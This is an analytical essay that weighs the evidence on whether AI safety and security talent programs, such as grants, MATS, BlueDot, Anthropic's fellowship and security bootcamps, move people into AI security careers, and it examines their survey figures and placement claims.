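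Robi Rahman moved from chemical engineering into data science. During his grant he wrote software to identify endangered animals and did research for Stanford's 2023 AI Index Report. He then spent two years at Epoch AI, tracking the algorithms, investment and hardware behind advanced AI, and now works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Technical governance can include ways of verifying what a computing cluster is doing, which is on Chaver's shortlist, but his profile doesn't describe his current work in that much detail.

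Cecil Abungu was a constitutional lawyer. A grant in early 2020 paid for a year of AI governance research at two institutes, and a second in late 2021 supported his PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. He combines the PhD with work for a program that develops AI governance researchers in Africa. Coefficient Giving also funds that program.

Cai thinks that without the money the move would have come several months later, and Abungu says he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the PhD. Those effects are believable and useful, but neither claims that he would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

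The profiles can't be used to calculate a success rate because Coefficient Giving chose whom to profile and doesn't say in them how many people it funded. Four successes would mean a rate of at least 50% if it had funded eight people, but at least 4% if it had funded 100. The number funded is probably closer to 100. Open Philanthropy's $6.7 million for individuals from 2022 to 2024 would have paid for about 106 grants of BlueDot's average size, though the real average may have been quite different.

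The lack of a security professional among the four profiles doesn't prove much either. If one recipient in ten came from security, four profiles picked at random would still include none of them about two times in three. A funder also wants to profile people who are happy to have their careers described in public, and someone who now guards model weights against foreign intelligence services might well say no.

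### Two other careers that nearly count

The earliest case is a reader who said Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post led them to apply to Google's security rotation. This is better evidence of cause than most testimonials because the reader named one specific action and did so a few days before starting, while respondents to most alumni surveys have to reconstruct their motives years later.

But the rotation was an internal program, so the reader already worked at Google and didn't need to persuade a new employer. Someone later asked in the comments where the reader had ended up. The thread doesn't show whether they stayed in security, let alone whether they went on to protect AI models.

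A more recent case is Theorem, which MATS lists among the startups its alumni co-founded in its call for applicants for summer 2026. Jason Gross, one of Theorem's co-founders, gave a talk on software verification at the Las Vegas forum in 2025. Chaver lists the company under securing code written by AI, one of the better-staffed areas outside the shortlist. Theorem shows that a research fellowship can lead people into security work, though in this case not into guarding frontier models.

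### Anthropic's fellows

More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. It says it has helped many more do safety work elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

The 35% is probably the most reliable figure in the table, because Anthropic can check it against its own payroll rather than rely on a survey. It would be about 70 people if all 200 had finished, and fewer if some are still fellows. It excludes those who found safety jobs at other organizations, so the total share working in AI safety must be higher.

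AI security is only one of six research areas the program names, and Anthropic doesn't report security fellows separately, so a security engineer can't tell from the published figure how many of them it hired. If 20 of the 200 were security fellows, Anthropic could have hired all of them or none. It's also unclear whether a fellow who joined the company's security team would count as working "on AI safety".

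The publication rate is even less useful as a guide to jobs. One of Anthropic's two main examples of security work is research on exploiting smart contracts, which concerns other people's software. In the other, a fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks, and it became a key part of the safeguards Anthropic put on models at its ASL-3 protection level. That fellow helped prevent unauthorized use of a frontier model, but such a contribution would not be reflected in a placement rate if the fellow then went back to a university.

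An employer that runs a four-month fellowship can watch each candidate work for much longer than any interview allows, so we should expect a fairly high hiring rate even if the fellowship teaches people little. This hardly matters to an applicant who wants to work at Anthropic, because a long, paid trial is valuable in itself.

### Alumni surveys from AI safety in general

MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts in early to mid-2024. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS combines the two groups to reach 78%. That figure overstates how many had jobs, since an independent researcher may have a good grant or may be living on savings.

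The survey received replies from 46% of alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36% if none of the non-respondents did, and 90% if all of them did. Counting only people with a job or internship lowers the minimum to 22%. In the survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, so many of them were probably determined to enter the field anyway.

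MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer the voluntary survey.

MATS omits this caution from its call for applicants, where it says that about 80% of alumni now work directly in "AI safety/security". The figure combines the two fields, so it is useless to security engineers. Applied to all 446 fellows, 80% would be about 357 people, roughly three times Chaver's count of 120 for all of AI infrastructure security. So roughly two-thirds of those alumni must be doing something else, and the real proportion is probably much higher, since most of the 120 presumably never went through MATS. This bound is rough because Chaver's count probably leaves out some company security staff, but it would take a lot of them to change the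 conclusion.

LASR Labs, another research program, uses the same wording in recruitment posts, saying that 90% of its alumni have gone on to "AI safety/security". LASR Labs has not published a report to support the figure, according to the audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* Only two of the 17 programs in the audit gave the response rate behind their claims, and none had defined its measures of success before a cohort began. The audit did not cover the AI Security Bootcamp, Heron's fellowship or Navigators.

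*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the average across fellowships is probably not much above 80% and gives reasons why it might be lower, especially for short or remote programs. The bootcamp is short and Heron's fellowship is mostly remote. But both recruit people with established careers, who may find it easier to get hired than recent graduates. The general figures don't show whether format or experience matters more.

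BlueDot Impact has made the most careful attempt to separate its own effect from other influences. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares what participants were doing when they applied with what they were doing about two years later. BlueDot made 342 offers, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. At the start, 18 participants were working on AI safety. By 2024, 123 were doing so more or less full-time, or 37% of the cohort.

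BlueDot estimated that 20 of the 105 additional people working on AI safety would not have been doing so without the course, and that the course had sped up or improved the work of the other 85. It based these estimates on participants' original career plans and later survey answers. At £440 for each of the 342 offers, the course cost about £1,200 for every person working in the field, and about £7,500 for each of the 20 who would not otherwise have been.

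Even 20 is uncertain, because AI safety grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, and the news or new vacancies would have drawn in some people who had no plans to enter it. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because they are already interested, so nobody can know which of their later steps it caused. But an organization that attributes only a fifth of the increase to itself is at least trying to estimate its own effect, which is the right thing to measure.

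BlueDot's more recent claims are harder to use. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports that more than 10,000 people have been trained since 2022 and that hundreds now work to make AI go well, which suggests less than 10%. The audit of 17 programs quotes BlueDot as claiming that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, with no definition of such a role. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people. Both claims could be true if many of the people trained never graduated, or if impactful roles include work outside AI, but a reader can't tell.

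BlueDot gets a report at the end of each career-transition grant and may ask for a follow-up later. It should therefore know how most of its 84 grants turned out, or be able to find out with little effort, and could say how many went to security professionals.

### Where AI companies found their security staff

If AI companies can fill their security teams through ordinary recruitment, programs have less to add. The early growth of Anthropic's team suggests they often can. The team had a few dozen people by February 2024, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The AI Security Bootcamp, Heron's fellowship and Anthropic's own fellowship all began later, so none of them could have supplied those people.

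Clinton came from Google to lead the team. Many of the others probably also came from large technology companies, though one leader's background is weak evidence about a whole team. Some of the few dozen members could instead have come through Ladish's recruiting or Clinton's reading group without appearing in any program's records.

Anthropic and OpenAI together made 55 of the counterintelligence hires described earlier between the start of 2026 and mid-November, while the bootcamp's London and Singapore runs had a total of at most 32 places over two years. The counterintelligence jobs are not the ones the bootcamp prepares people for, but programs of this size could not have been the main source of staff for companies hiring at this rate.

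A recruiter at Anthropic already knows how to find the mid-career engineers at the top of Chaver's list of shortages, and those engineers can find the jobs themselves. The *Opportunities Board* listed the Las Vegas bootcamp alongside an OpenAI vacancy for a researcher on threats from AI agents and a technical security post at an organization called Security Level 5. A qualified reader could have applied for either job without attending the bootcamp.

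This evidence is mostly about two rich, well-known employers. A think tank or a four-person startup can't match their salaries and has no recruiters in the cloud industry, so it may depend much more on fellowships and forums. Any additional placements from security programs are probably mostly at small employers like these.

### Why the organizers publish so little

The organizers of the security programs don't seem to have explained their silence, but some likely reasons are easy to guess.

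Their programs are young. This is a good explanation for Navigators, whose participants can stay for two years, and a fair one for Heron. It is weaker for the London bootcamp, which could have checked its participants' jobs after six months and after a year. It hardly applies to the AI Security Forum, which grew out of a 2023 meeting.

Some of the jobs are confidential. In a group of 12 people who all know each other, even an anonymous total could give someone away. Organizers can deal with most of this by combining cohorts and leaving out employers. Here is an invented example of what the bootcamp could publish:

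> We know the current jobs of 26 of our first 32 participants. Seven work mainly on protecting frontier AI systems. Two of the seven already did so before the course.

That gives away no names, and an applicant would learn more from it than from a page of testimonials.

Small cohorts are a poor basis for calculating a precise effect, but they make it easier to report what happened to everyone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published the background, main work and next steps of all 12 fellows in its first fellowship, a three-month AI policy program that ended in October 2024. A complete list avoids the problem with Coefficient Giving's profiles because readers can also see the people whose careers didn't change much.

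Lack of funding may be the main reason a program publishes an outside assessment. AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 audited programs that commissioned one and published it in full. The research program has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year without a grant from a major funder. In the discussion below the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that AI Safety Camp did this because its fundraising had gone badly, and that better-funded programs had little incentive to do the same.

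Kidd also wrote that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never made them public. The security programs' funders may therefore know more than they have published. That may not be true of the London bootcamp, since a funder has less reason to investigate a small grant than one of many millions. Another commenter pointed out that public assessments would help applicants judge whether a program is worth their time.
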